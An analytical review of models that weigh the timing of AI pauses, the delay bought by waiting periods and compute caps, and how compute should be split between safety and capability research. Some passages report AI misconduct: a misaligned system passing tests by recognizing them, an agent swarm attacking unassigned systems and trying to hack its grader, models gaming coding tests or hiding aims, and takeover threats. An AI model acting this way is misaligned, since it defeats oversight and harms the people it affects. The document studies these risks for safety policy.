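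In the model, however, these tests are never fooled. Outside it, a misaligned system that recognized a test and behaved well would pass regardless of its risk, so the result would give the testers no information. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for later work, but a small change to the waiting rule gives a rough version. Suppose the goal is to maximize the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch. Deaths from aging no longer count against waiting, because new generations replace the people who die. The cost of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, might end humanity first. If the yearly chance of that is *b*, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to

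*b* / (*r* + *b*).

The table compares the two views, assuming an initial risk of 50% and a background extinction hazard of 0.1% a year. All inputs are illustrative.

| Rate of safety progress (*r*) | Wait, counting existing people | Risk at launch | Wait, maximizing survival | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none | 50% | 170 years | 9% |
| 0.1 | 9.5 years | 19% | 39 years | 1% |
| 1 | 3 years | 2.4% | 6 years | 0.1% |

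At *r* = 0.1, humanity's chance of surviving is 95% with the 39-year wait and 80% with the 9.5-year wait.

People who expect fast safety progress can disagree about ethics and still want fairly similar pauses. If progress is slow, people who care only about the lifespans of those alive today would favor launching now, while people with wider concerns would favor waiting for generations. In the dispute in Section 1, Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which amounts to believing in fast progress, or a high *r*. Two years would cut a 50% risk to 7% at *r* = 1, but only to 41% at *r* = 0.1. Lifland expects safety to take many years, which supports a long pause only for people with the wider concerns. The same is true of the halt MIRI proposes, which could last several decades.

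The impersonal view allows deployment while some risk remains. Binder (2021) weighed the same two dangers in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In the illustration, a background hazard of 0.5% a year would raise the acceptable risk to about 5% and shorten the wait to 24 years. Binder also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than humanity should. Sharing safety techniques might then increase existential risk, because an actor who had been holding back could decide the odds were now good enough.

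The expected-value case for pausing is strongest at the start. With a 50% risk and *r* = 0.1, a one-year pause cuts the risk from AI by about 5 percentage points and adds about 0.05 points of background risk. Bostrom made the classic version of the argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he calculated that for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this as the first step in a common argument for slowing AI and objects that the argument seems to need non-utilitarian assumptions. A utilitarian has no reason to prefer humans as such. If the AI systems that replaced humanity had valuable lives, a takeover would not waste the future, and Bostrom's calculation would overstate the loss. The case for a pause therefore rests partly on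 caring about humanity in particular.

Most people's values probably lie somewhere between the two columns. The reader who corrected Bostrom's table also tested the effect of people giving up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls 10% a year, the recommended delay grows from 8 months to 11 years, life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch drops from 19% to about 6%. Every case in the table now calls for a delay of at least four years, including those that had called for launching immediately. The argument for haste therefore holds only if people give future generations almost no weight.

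### Economic growth against extinction

AI could raise consumption as well as lengthen lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long society should run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to illustrate the trade-off.

A year of an American's life is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption, judging by what people pay to reduce small risks of death. Running the AI for another year raises consumption by 10% but sacrifices 1% of the value of life, so it is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so when to stop depends on how quickly this happens.

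| How the value of extra consumption falls | Years of running the AI | Growth in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so there is always a reason to keep running the AI. In the other two rows, well-being has a ceiling, and even infinite wealth could not raise it much above a comfortable American's current level. The decision is also very sensitive to the risk. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, the AI should never run, even with logarithmic utility.

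Jones finds one large exception to the cautious results. If AI also reduces mortality, the benefit and the danger are both measured in years of life, and the benefit doesn't fade as people get richer. Suppose AI doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and people discounted their own futures by 1% a year. Even with a ceiling on well-being, they should accept a 25% chance of extinction. This is Bostrom's launch-or-never test with different inputs:

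1 − (0.005 + 0.01) / (0.01 + 0.01) = 25%.

Bostrom calculates that developing advanced AI is worth up to a 97% risk of extinction, while Jones puts the limit at 25%. Bostrom's limit is higher because he assumes a 35-fold gain in life expectancy and doesn't discount future years. Neither limit comes from evidence about AI.

Jones's 40 years also depends on a simplifying assumption in his first model, that growth stops for good once the AI stops running. Houlden's (2024) extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, allows ordinary growth of 2% a year without AI. In a version very close to Jones's logarithmic case, the best length of time to run the AI then falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the chance of extinction from about 31% to 14%.

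Houlden then adds a six-month pause. The AI now produces 30% growth with a 1% yearly risk, and the pause lowers that risk by a twentieth or a tenth. In most cases the pause reduces welfare because it delays the growth. It helps only when the value of extra consumption falls slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk by a tenth. The largest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future, while losses are around 0.4%.

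When Houlden used the model to find the best pause length, the original results were mostly against pausing at all. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the code had mistakenly settled on local optima, meaning pause lengths that no small change could improve, when a very different length would have been better. In the corrected results, a pause is the better choice in more cases. Houlden left the old table in place beneath a notice, so anyone who cites it without reading the notice will understate the case for pausing. A short pause can be worse than none even where a long one would be better than both, so evidence against a six-month pause isn't necessarily evidence against a six-year one.

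Other economists have reached more cautious conclusions. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner compare the welfare effects of scenarios ranging from extinction to abundance and find that in some cases a representative person would prefer that nobody ever develop transformative AI.

### The 97% lottery and other objections

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the probability of doom in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A reader applied this to a deal that kills 97% of people, chosen at random, so that the other 3% can live 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the present 40, so the deal passes the launch-or-never test. Almost everyone would find the deal monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should think Bostrom's gamble is even worse,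 because the deal at least leaves survivors who can have descendants.

Bostrom replied that the test shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable, and that his later models include more of what matters. He also thought there might be reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from allowing technology to advance. A lottery gives everyone the same chance but produces extremely unequal results, which many people consider bad in itself. These are good reasons to think the lottery is worse than the model implies, but they are also reasons not to judge the original gamble by life expectancy alone. The reader added that in the later models, too, the best choice is often to launch at high risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls 5% a year, launching at the best time in the basic timing model still carries a 32% risk.

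In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent. He objects that its calculation counts only people alive today, includes their well-being but ignores most of what they want, and leaves out their consent. He thinks that building superintelligence should require the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people would find it absurd to be offered a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030.

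Bostrom has answered some of the criticism in comments on the paper. He wrote that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance" about the person-affecting view, only that it could be one part of a more plausible view. He also pointed out that a patient can consult an analysis of the surgery and still make the final decision. He argues that people's concern for their families roughly cancels out, since parents want a later launch for their children's sake and children want an earlier one for their parents'. That argument doesn't work for people who want humanity to continue after everyone they know is dead, because no opposite preference offsets theirs. Bostrom concedes that this preference belongs in the impersonal analysis he has yet to write.

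Häggström anticipated the first reply and calls it a deniability clause. The paper says that it implies no particular policy, but it also says, without qualification, that surgery is "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, and a policymaker is more likely to remember the analogy than the disclaimer.

Another objection is that death isn't the worst outcome. Several commenters worried about a future in which a few people control superintelligence and everyone else lives in permanent servitude. Bostrom's models have only two results, a long good life or death, so they can't represent this future. Including it would lower the acceptable risk, unless waiting made it more likely.

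### Would a paused technology restart?

In all of these models, a pause ends when it should. One way a pause could backfire, according to Bostrom, is that it "calcifies into a de facto permaban". People might be frightened of ending it and postpone the date each time it arrived. Or each new group of leaders might be fairly young and healthy, with decades to spare, and choose to wait.

The form of the pause affects this danger. If only the leading company stops, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A worldwide ban is more likely to become permanent, because no developer could continue and force a decision about whether to end the ban.

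Rerunning Bostrom's basic timing model each year shortens the recommended delay, contrary to one commenter's argument that it would give the same delay every time and so make the pause permanent. In the first illustration, the target risk stays at 19.4% while research lowers the actual risk, so after one year the recommended wait falls from 9.5 years to 8.5. A permanent pause would have to come from politics or from a change in what people wanted.

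Supporters of a pause doubt that it would last forever. One replied to Bostrom that a realistic global pause would have no fixed length, and that governments would lift it once they agreed either that the technology was safe or that the risk was worth taking. But if lifting the pause requires worldwide agreement, a few cautious governments could keep it going long after the risk had become small. Another supporter saw no hurry from a long-term perspective, because he thought that humanity would probably rebuild after a catastrophe and that a totalitarian regime without superintelligence would eventually collapse, though he wasn't confident of either assumption.

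In the illustrations, the chance of a permanent ban would have to be quite high to outweigh the benefits of a pause. Counting only existing people, with a 50% initial risk and *r* = 0.1, launching now gives 700 expected years, waiting 9.5 years gives about 900, and never launching gives 40. The pause is therefore better than an immediate launch if it has less than a 23% chance of becoming permanent. For someone maximizing humanity's survival, the 39-year pause is better if that chance is below 47%, even if a permanent ban counts as a total loss.

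How much humanity would lose under a permanent ban on superintelligence is disputed. At a constant background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity without superintelligence would last 1,000 years on average, which is very little compared with what might have been possible. The loss would be much smaller if people found other ways to reduce that risk. An agreement that expires unless governments renew it reduces the chance of a permanent ban, because development restarts by default. Bostrom considers a short pause of this kind between the United States and China, with inspectors checking that the largest AI centers are idle, and thinks such limited agreements might be less likely to become permanent.

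## How much time would proposed slowdowns buy?

In Section 5's models, a decision-maker can choose the length of a pause. But the measures under discussion in late 2026 are rules about how AI companies may use their models and chips, and estimating how many months of delay such a rule would produce requires another model. The main published estimates come from the AI Futures Project's takeoff model.

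### How better AI speeds up AI research

In this model, an AI system's capabilities depend on its effective compute, which is the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A new method that gets the same result from half the chips doubles effective compute, just as buying twice as many chips would. The model takes the growth in chips as given, so the feedback comes through improvements in the methods.

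Researchers find better methods by running experiments. The number they can run depends on research labor, such as writing code, and on the computing power available. The amount they learn from each one depends on their research taste, or skill at choosing experiments. As AI systems improve, they take over more of the coding and later become good at choosing experiments too. Researchers then find better methods sooner, which makes the next AI systems more capable, and those systems speed up the research again. Meanwhile, the easy discoveries run out, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Progress keeps accelerating only if the help from AI grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

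The project tracks this process with milestones. At the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate nearly all white-collar work. Superintelligence comes later still. A policy can delay some of these milestones more than others.

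Because of the loop, AI has to speed up researchers far more than it speeds up overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the case where progress doubles. Suppose chips and methods have each contributed half of past growth in effective compute. If the growth in chips stays the same, methods must improve three times as fast, because ½ + ½ × 3 = 2. If methods contributed two-thirds of past growth, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

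Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally for finding methods, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor. Tripling that rate therefore takes nine times the labor. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share of the acceleration, she gets a range of 4 to 9 times the labor, then raises her estimate to about 10 because faster research has already used up some of the easier discoveries. This is like every researcher working ten times as fast, which a company couldn't achieve by hiring ten times as many people.

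### What METR found at Anthropic

Cotra was responding to a METR study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The study took 11 weeks between August and October 2026, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR staff examined internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in training compute didn't explain the change. They tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

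The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might help competitors. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, notes that the redactions include the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration.

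Lifland and colleagues translated the finding into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.3 if the overall acceleration was 1.4-fold, and from 1.1 to 2.3 across the full range.

Each simulation in the group's model draws different inputs and so produces a different path of AI progress. The group then kept only the paths in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median arrival date for SAR in these paths is February 2027. The median moves later if the paths must also show a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, because that implies a slower rise than in most of the first set.

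Filtering is a reasonable way to use new evidence, but here it kept only paths the group had considered unlikely. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November. If the model's structure is wrong, the remaining paths may match METR's number for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss but reached no strong conclusion. They also compared the result with simpler methods, most of which extend recent trends and put SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their overall forecasts give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

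Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks AI has been given too much of the credit. METR ruled out training compute as the main explanation, but not compute for experiments, and companies have good reason to give more of that compute to researchers who have become more productive. Tadepalli expects AI and experiment compute to be about equally important. Under the same logarithmic calculation, AI's share of a doubling would then be about 1.4-fold.

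Tadepalli also doubts the figures for labor. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported working 12 times faster with the latest model. But Tadepalli calculates that even with a sevenfold speedup, Anthropic would do better to fire 98% of its researchers than to give up frontier AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use frontier AI rather than the older GPT-5.2. That implies frontier AI speeds up their work about 1.3-fold and overall progress by only 10–12%. Tadepalli suspects the true effect is larger, but not by much.

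This dispute affects estimates of how much time a slowdown would buy, as well as forecast dates. A waiting period slows progress by keeping the newest AI out of research, so it buys less time if much of the acceleration comes from extra experiment compute. In that case, a cap on research compute would look better by comparison.

### Estimates of the delay

The table lists the published estimates. All are for AI development without other major slowdowns.

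| Measure | When it applies | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day waiting period | from January 2027 | SAR | about 2 months |
| 60–90-day waiting period | from January 2027 | TED-AI | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | throughout takeoff | SAR | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | throughout takeoff | TED-AI | about 4 weeks |
| 60-day waiting period | each new frontier model | superintelligence | 126 days |
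| 14-day waiting period | each new frontier model | superintelligence | 37 days |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | once | dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 15% cap on compute for capability research | from January 2027 | "intelligence explosion" | about 1 year |

The two estimates for superintelligence come from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and the one for the compute cap comes from Larsen and Dean. The rest are Lifland's. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, so their results are a check on Lifland's calculations but not on the model. Their results are consistent with his, since a 60-day wait delays TED-AI by perhaps three and a half months and superintelligence, which comes later, by about four.

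Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, so half of the simulations gave shorter delays. The project's online policy explorer shows a policy's effect in a single example trajectory, which can be far from the median.

Lifland also calls his assumptions for the longer wait generous. He assumes that it starts in January 2027, which would be remarkably fast for a law that is still an outline, and that it covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could keep using smaller upgrades in its research, which would shorten the delay.

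### Why research continues during the wait

A waiting period bars researchers from using the newest model to improve later ones, so they continue their work with the best model that has already finished its wait. Gould and Bostock say the resulting delays are short because this older model is only slightly behind.

Suppose the older model lets a company work at twice the historical pace, and the new one would raise that to 2.5 times. During a 60-day wait the company gets through 120 days' worth of work instead of 150. It makes up the missing 30 days' worth in 12 days once it can use the new model, so the 60-day wait has cost it only 12 days. In general, the time lost is

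wait × (1 − old pace / new pace).

If the new model would have raised the pace from 2 to 5, the loss is 36 days. The loss approaches the full 60 days only if the new model would have raised the pace so much that the work done without it is negligible by comparison.

The losses add up from one model to the next. If improvements come in many small steps and the wait is short, the total is roughly

wait × ln(final pace / starting pace).

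By this rule, the delay equals the wait once research has sped up 2.7-fold and is twice the wait at 7.4-fold. That explains why the 14-day wait delays SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. The rule overstates the effect of longer waits, which add less delay per day of waiting. Gould and Bostock also find this, with the delay per day of waiting falling from 2.6 days for a 14-day wait to 2.1 for a 60-day wait.

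Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, used simpler arithmetic. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, and that no progress would happen during each 14-day wait. That gives 6 × 14 = 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37. Häggström meant this as a generous estimate, and he still found the offer woefully inadequate.

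The rule could also block the training of the next model. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, considers but rejects this. Under that proposal, a company gives an auditor a digital fingerprint of each saved version of a model, then uses that version only for safety testing until the period ends. Training can continue in the meantime. Pausing it would give developers a reason to save fewer versions for testing, and better methods would accumulate unused, which could then cause a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumed.

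Anthropic's pretraining delay buys so little for a similar reason. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, but research into better methods continues while the company waits. When training starts, it can use whatever the researchers found in those six weeks. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2–3 days is slightly too low, though he considers the measure less important than a 14-day wait kept up throughout takeoff.

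A compute cap has more effect because it takes away inputs that researchers can't easily replace. Larsen and Dean illustrate their disclosure scheme with a company that uses 64% of its compute for capability research. A 15% cap would cut that share by about three-quarters. If experiment compute fell in the same proportion, Cotra's square-root rule implies the company would find better methods at about half the old rate (√(15/64) ≈ 0.48). The cap would slow progress further because it also covers training runs and the AI systems that do the research. Larsen and Dean call their one-year figure a rough estimate and aren't very confident in any detail of the plan.

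The model allows for a longer waiting period. Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the 60 to 90 days substantially, and Lifland recommends a longer period. The AI Futures Project had previously suggested a rule that only AIs trained at least nine months earlier could do AI research. Under the rule of thumb, delaying TED-AI by a year would require a wait of at least six months.

### If AI judgment improves slowly

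All of these figures assume a fast takeoff. In ronbodkin (2026), *AI Takeoff*, a variant of the model splits research taste into transfer, the skill of choosing small experiments whose gains carry over to full-sized models, and validity, the skill of recognizing whether a better score means a better model. For instance, a change might raise a model's score on coding tests only because the model has learned to exploit flaws in the tests.

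AI can quickly practice predicting whether a gain will transfer to a larger training run, because the result is known soon after the run. Validity is harder to learn because people may disagree about what counts as better, and it may take months of customer use to find out.

In the AI Futures Model, an AI's research taste improves by 3 standard deviations, measured among human researchers, for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If human taste follows a bell curve, an AI that began at the average would be better than 99.9% of researchers after such a year. The variant keeps this rate for transfer but uses 0.5 standard deviations for validity, which would put the AI ahead of only 69%.

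With both skills at 3, TED-AI arrives in June 2027, close to the original model's median of July 2027. With validity at 0.5, it arrives in February 2029. Changing this one assumption moves the date by 20 months, more than any measure in the table does.

The delay from a waiting period may change much less, because in the rule of thumb it depends on how much research speeds up, not on how long the speedup takes. If a 60-day wait delays TED-AI by about four months in both versions, it extends the time remaining in December 2026 by more than half if TED-AI would otherwise arrive in June 2027, but by only about 15% if it would otherwise arrive in February 2029. This is a simplification, because the two versions may not reach the same research pace by the time TED-AI arrives.

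There is little direct evidence for choosing between 0.5 and 3. METR's findings mostly concern tasks with clear answers, where validity matters least. Tadepalli makes a related point about the step from SAR to TED-AI. Many people with longer timelines accept that AI could automate AI research but expect a shortage of data from other fields to hold it back afterward. METR measured progress toward SAR, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds about TED-AI.

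The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that even fully automating tasks would cause a sudden acceleration. AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, but they still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work that nobody can specify well enough to delegate, so research would also have a human bottleneck. He values that bottleneck because it keeps people in control. He therefore thinks it is more important to regulate a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, than to regulate the amount of compute. Waiting periods target the same loop, so a person can favor them without believing the takeoff model.

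### From months to lower risk

A delay lowers the risk only if something useful happens during it. In his first essay, Amodei expects an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability to help a lot, because current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. More time would also give the public a say in how society uses the technology.

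Amodei had two reasons for urgency. The first was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

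By the estimates in the table, Amodei's specific proposals would not buy the year or two he asks for. Gould and Bostock make this point, while leaving open whether a year or two would be enough. The 60–90-day wait would buy less than half a year, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would buy roughly a tenth of a year. Amodei presents the 14 days as a small first step, and his outline for a law includes other restraints, including a block on training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. How long that would delay progress depends on how fast safety improves, which a model of capabilities can't predict. The AI Futures Project considers compute caps more promising.

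Section 5's formula gives a rough idea of what a delay is worth. The table assumes that the risk starts at 50% and that safety research lowers it at a rate *r*.

| Extra time | Risk afterward if *r* = 1 | Risk afterward if *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 46% | 49.6% |
| 4 months | 36% | 48% |
| 1 year | 18% | 45% |
| 2 years | 7% | 41% |
| 10 years | under 0.01% | 18% |

Someone who expects fast safety progress should value even a four-month delay highly, but if progress is slow, none of the measures Anthropic has proposed or adopted would change the risk much through delay alone. The AI Futures Project's takeoff model can supply the first column of this table but provides no information about *r*.

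A slow takeoff wouldn't necessarily make the safety problem easier to solve, either. Telling whether a model is truly aligned or only passes the tests requires judging whether the tests are valid. If AI systems are slow to develop that judgment, they may also be slow to help with alignment research, and the 20 extra months in the variant would be worth less than they appear.

Besides slowing development, waiting periods might lower the risk by giving testers 14 or 60 days with each new model before it can influence its successors. If they find that it sabotages code or hides its aims, the company can keep it out of research altogether. This benefit depends on the quality of the tests, and annawang warns that some problems, such as those that appear only in swarms or during long tasks, are hard to find in a short period. Lifland sees some value in the 14-day experiment as practice for longer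 waits.

### How much time would be enough?

Amodei and the AI Futures Project could agree on the length of every delay in the table and still disagree about whether it would be enough. In his second essay, Amodei writes that with the right choices people can make the risks of AI "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Lifland thinks making AI safe would take many years, even allowing for what he calls the companies' nebulous plans to use AI to speed up safety research.

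Part of this gap comes from how much safety each of them wants. Greatly reducing a risk takes less time than making it very small. In the illustration with *r* = 1, one year cuts the risk from 50% to 18%, but getting it down to 1% takes almost four years. With *r* = 0.1, getting it down to 1% takes 39 years. Lifland wants nobody to build existentially dangerous AI until developers know with high confidence how to make it safe. By that standard, Amodei's year or two could be too short even if safety research went as well as he hopes.

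Other critics doubt that more time for careful work would solve the problem. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei believes that excellent operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate for superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. No one can say in advance how long such a pause would last, because it would depend on progress in those two areas.

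Larsen and Dean think the year's delay from their own proposal would most likely fail to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that time to adopt a more lasting policy, such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A or MIRI's treaty, which they call Plan S. The year therefore has to be long enough for governments to reach an agreement, even if it is far too short for researchers to solve alignment. It may also be about as long as the United States can slow down alone without falling behind China, since a year under the cap could use up the whole 6-to-12-month lead that Amodei describes.

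## How do the models divide effort between safety research and slowing down?

Slowing AI down and speeding up safety research each make the other more valuable. In Section 5's formula, the risk after *t* years is *P*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>, where *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. Safety research raises *r*, and slowing AI down raises *t*. Only their product matters, so a 10% increase in either has the same effect.

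The value of an extra year therefore depends on how many years are left. If AI will become dangerous in two years, one more year raises *t* by half, and safety researchers would have to become 50% more productive to match it. If twenty years remain, a 5% increase in productivity would be enough. Short timelines like those in Section 6 therefore strengthen the case for slowing down, provided that a year's delay is no harder to get when dangerous AI is close.

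The table assumes a 50% risk at the start and two years until launch.

| Rate of safety progress (*r*) | Risk with no change | Risk if either *r* or *t* doubles | Risk if both double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49% | 48% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 34% | 22% |
| 1 | 7% | 0.9% | 0.02% |

When the research rate *r* is 0.1, doubling the available time lowers the risk by 7 percentage points on its own and by 11 points if the research rate has doubled too. At *r* = 1, either change removes most of the danger, so the other adds little. The two changes reinforce each other until the risk has fallen to about 37% of its starting level, after which each makes the other less useful. At *r* = 0.01, two more years hardly help. Someone who accepts that value should look for research that could raise *r* many times over, or for a delay of decades.

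Similar arithmetic applies to a person choosing a career. Suppose AI is five years away and 1,000 equally productive people work on alignment. A newcomer would add five years of work. Delaying AI by two days would add slightly more, because all 1,000 people would have two more days to work. But two days is a lot for one person to achieve. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining set AI back by only two or three days.

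### The other dangers of waiting

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) presents an early model of this kind, which compares the benefit of a year of alignment research with the danger of a year of exposure to other existential risks. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would carry a 50% risk and that research was lowering this by about one percentage point a year. At that pace, researchers would need about 50 years to solve alignment.

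McAleese uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war, builds up as long as the world remains in a dangerous condition. A step risk comes from a single event, such as the invention of a new technology. In this model, superintelligence is a step risk, and an aligned superintelligence could protect humanity from most other dangers.

Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, McAleese calculates that state risks such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change add only about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year. A year of delay would remove roughly 300 times as much risk as it added.

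Other new technologies make the comparison closer, because Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers come to about 8% for the century, not far below his 10% for AI. McAleese concludes that hurrying might reduce total risk if these dangers are larger than the one from AI, or growing. But the decision depends on how much each risk changes in a year, not on the totals for the century. Spread evenly over the century, 8% is about 0.08 percentage points a year, a twelfth of what McAleese expects a year of alignment research to remove. Someone who favors hurrying would have to think that alignment research reduces risk much more slowly than this, or that the other technologies will arrive during the delay.

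McAleese recommends safety research more firmly than slowing AI. If chips kept getting cheaper during a delay, many small groups might be able to build superintelligence when the delay ended, and some would have no safety team. One remedy would be to slow hardware progress too.

### Whose compute should pay for safety?

The AI company in Gan's model starts by using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. At this split, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A regulator wants to lower that chance by moving compute into safety research from one or both of the other uses.

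Taking compute from customers or from capability research speeds up safety research, but only the latter also slows AI. In choosing where to take compute from, the regulator is therefore also choosing whether to combine safety research with a slowdown.

Gan sets two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, about two months' worth. No capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the company.

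Cutting capability research means that customers get better models later and wait longer for the compute that becomes free when capability research ends. Halving its share of compute delays the finish by only 4.1 months, because Gan assumes that the pace of research depends on the square root of compute and that the company's total compute doubles every six months.

The comparison starts after customers have given up enough compute to raise safety's share to about 15%. The next unit of safety compute removes 25% more hazard if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers, but the resulting loss of services depends on how much of the freed compute customers can eventually use. The table measures this loss in the units of Gan's index.

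| Source of the next unit of safety compute | Services lost | Hazard removed per unit of services lost |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 39.3 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed compute | 66.1 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of it | 37.1 | 0.111 |

Customers are the better source of compute for safety research if they would get more than 63.5% of the company's compute after takeoff. Below that threshold, capability research is the better source, and the regulator should slow development too. Even when customers can use none of the freed compute, the best fixed split cuts capability research only from 50% to 40.7%, which delays the finish by a little over a month according to Gan's formulas.

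### From 75% to 51%

In Gan's main case, customers pay for all the extra safety research, most of it early in the takeoff. This research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. In both cases it removes about half of the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards. Letting the regulator slow capability research as well would lower the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

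These figures depend heavily on how productive safety research is. The AI Futures Project judged that the risk would fall from 75% to 40% if companies had to make a convincing case that their systems were safe. Gan treats this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff and works backward to a rate of safety progress. At the original 5% share, research then lowers the hazard by about 8% a month, or 64% a year. That is close to the *r* = 1 case in Section 5, so Gan's calculation assumes the kind of fast safety progress that Amodei expects and Lifland doubts.

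In Gan's model, half of safety progress needs no dedicated compute, because the company also learns from watching its deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety, so tripling that share speeds up safety progress by only a little over a third. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff ends, and that the regulator can see how the company uses its compute and enforce rules on that use.

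If safety progress is much slower than Gan's model assumes, slowing capability research can raise the risk. Half of the model's full-speed hazard is a state risk, which builds up each month that a dangerous AI system is in use, and slower development means more months at each level of capability. This extra exposure outweighs the benefit of more time to learn if safety research is less than about 16% as productive as assumed. The hazard would then fall by less than about 15% a year at the original safety share. Delay can't raise the risk this way in Bostrom's or McAleese's model, because both count the risk from AI only at launch.

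The small benefit from adding a slowdown also depends on the limit on lost services. In Gan's calibration, a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40%, compared with 51% for the extra safety research. The regulator can't choose that pause because customers would lose far more services than the limit allows. But the limit is a policy setting, and it comes to less than 0.4% of the services customers would receive over five years. Someone who worried more about extinction than about a few months of lost services would set it higher. When Gan triples it, taking further safety compute from capability research loses fewer services than taking it from elsewhere, however much of the freed compute customers can use.

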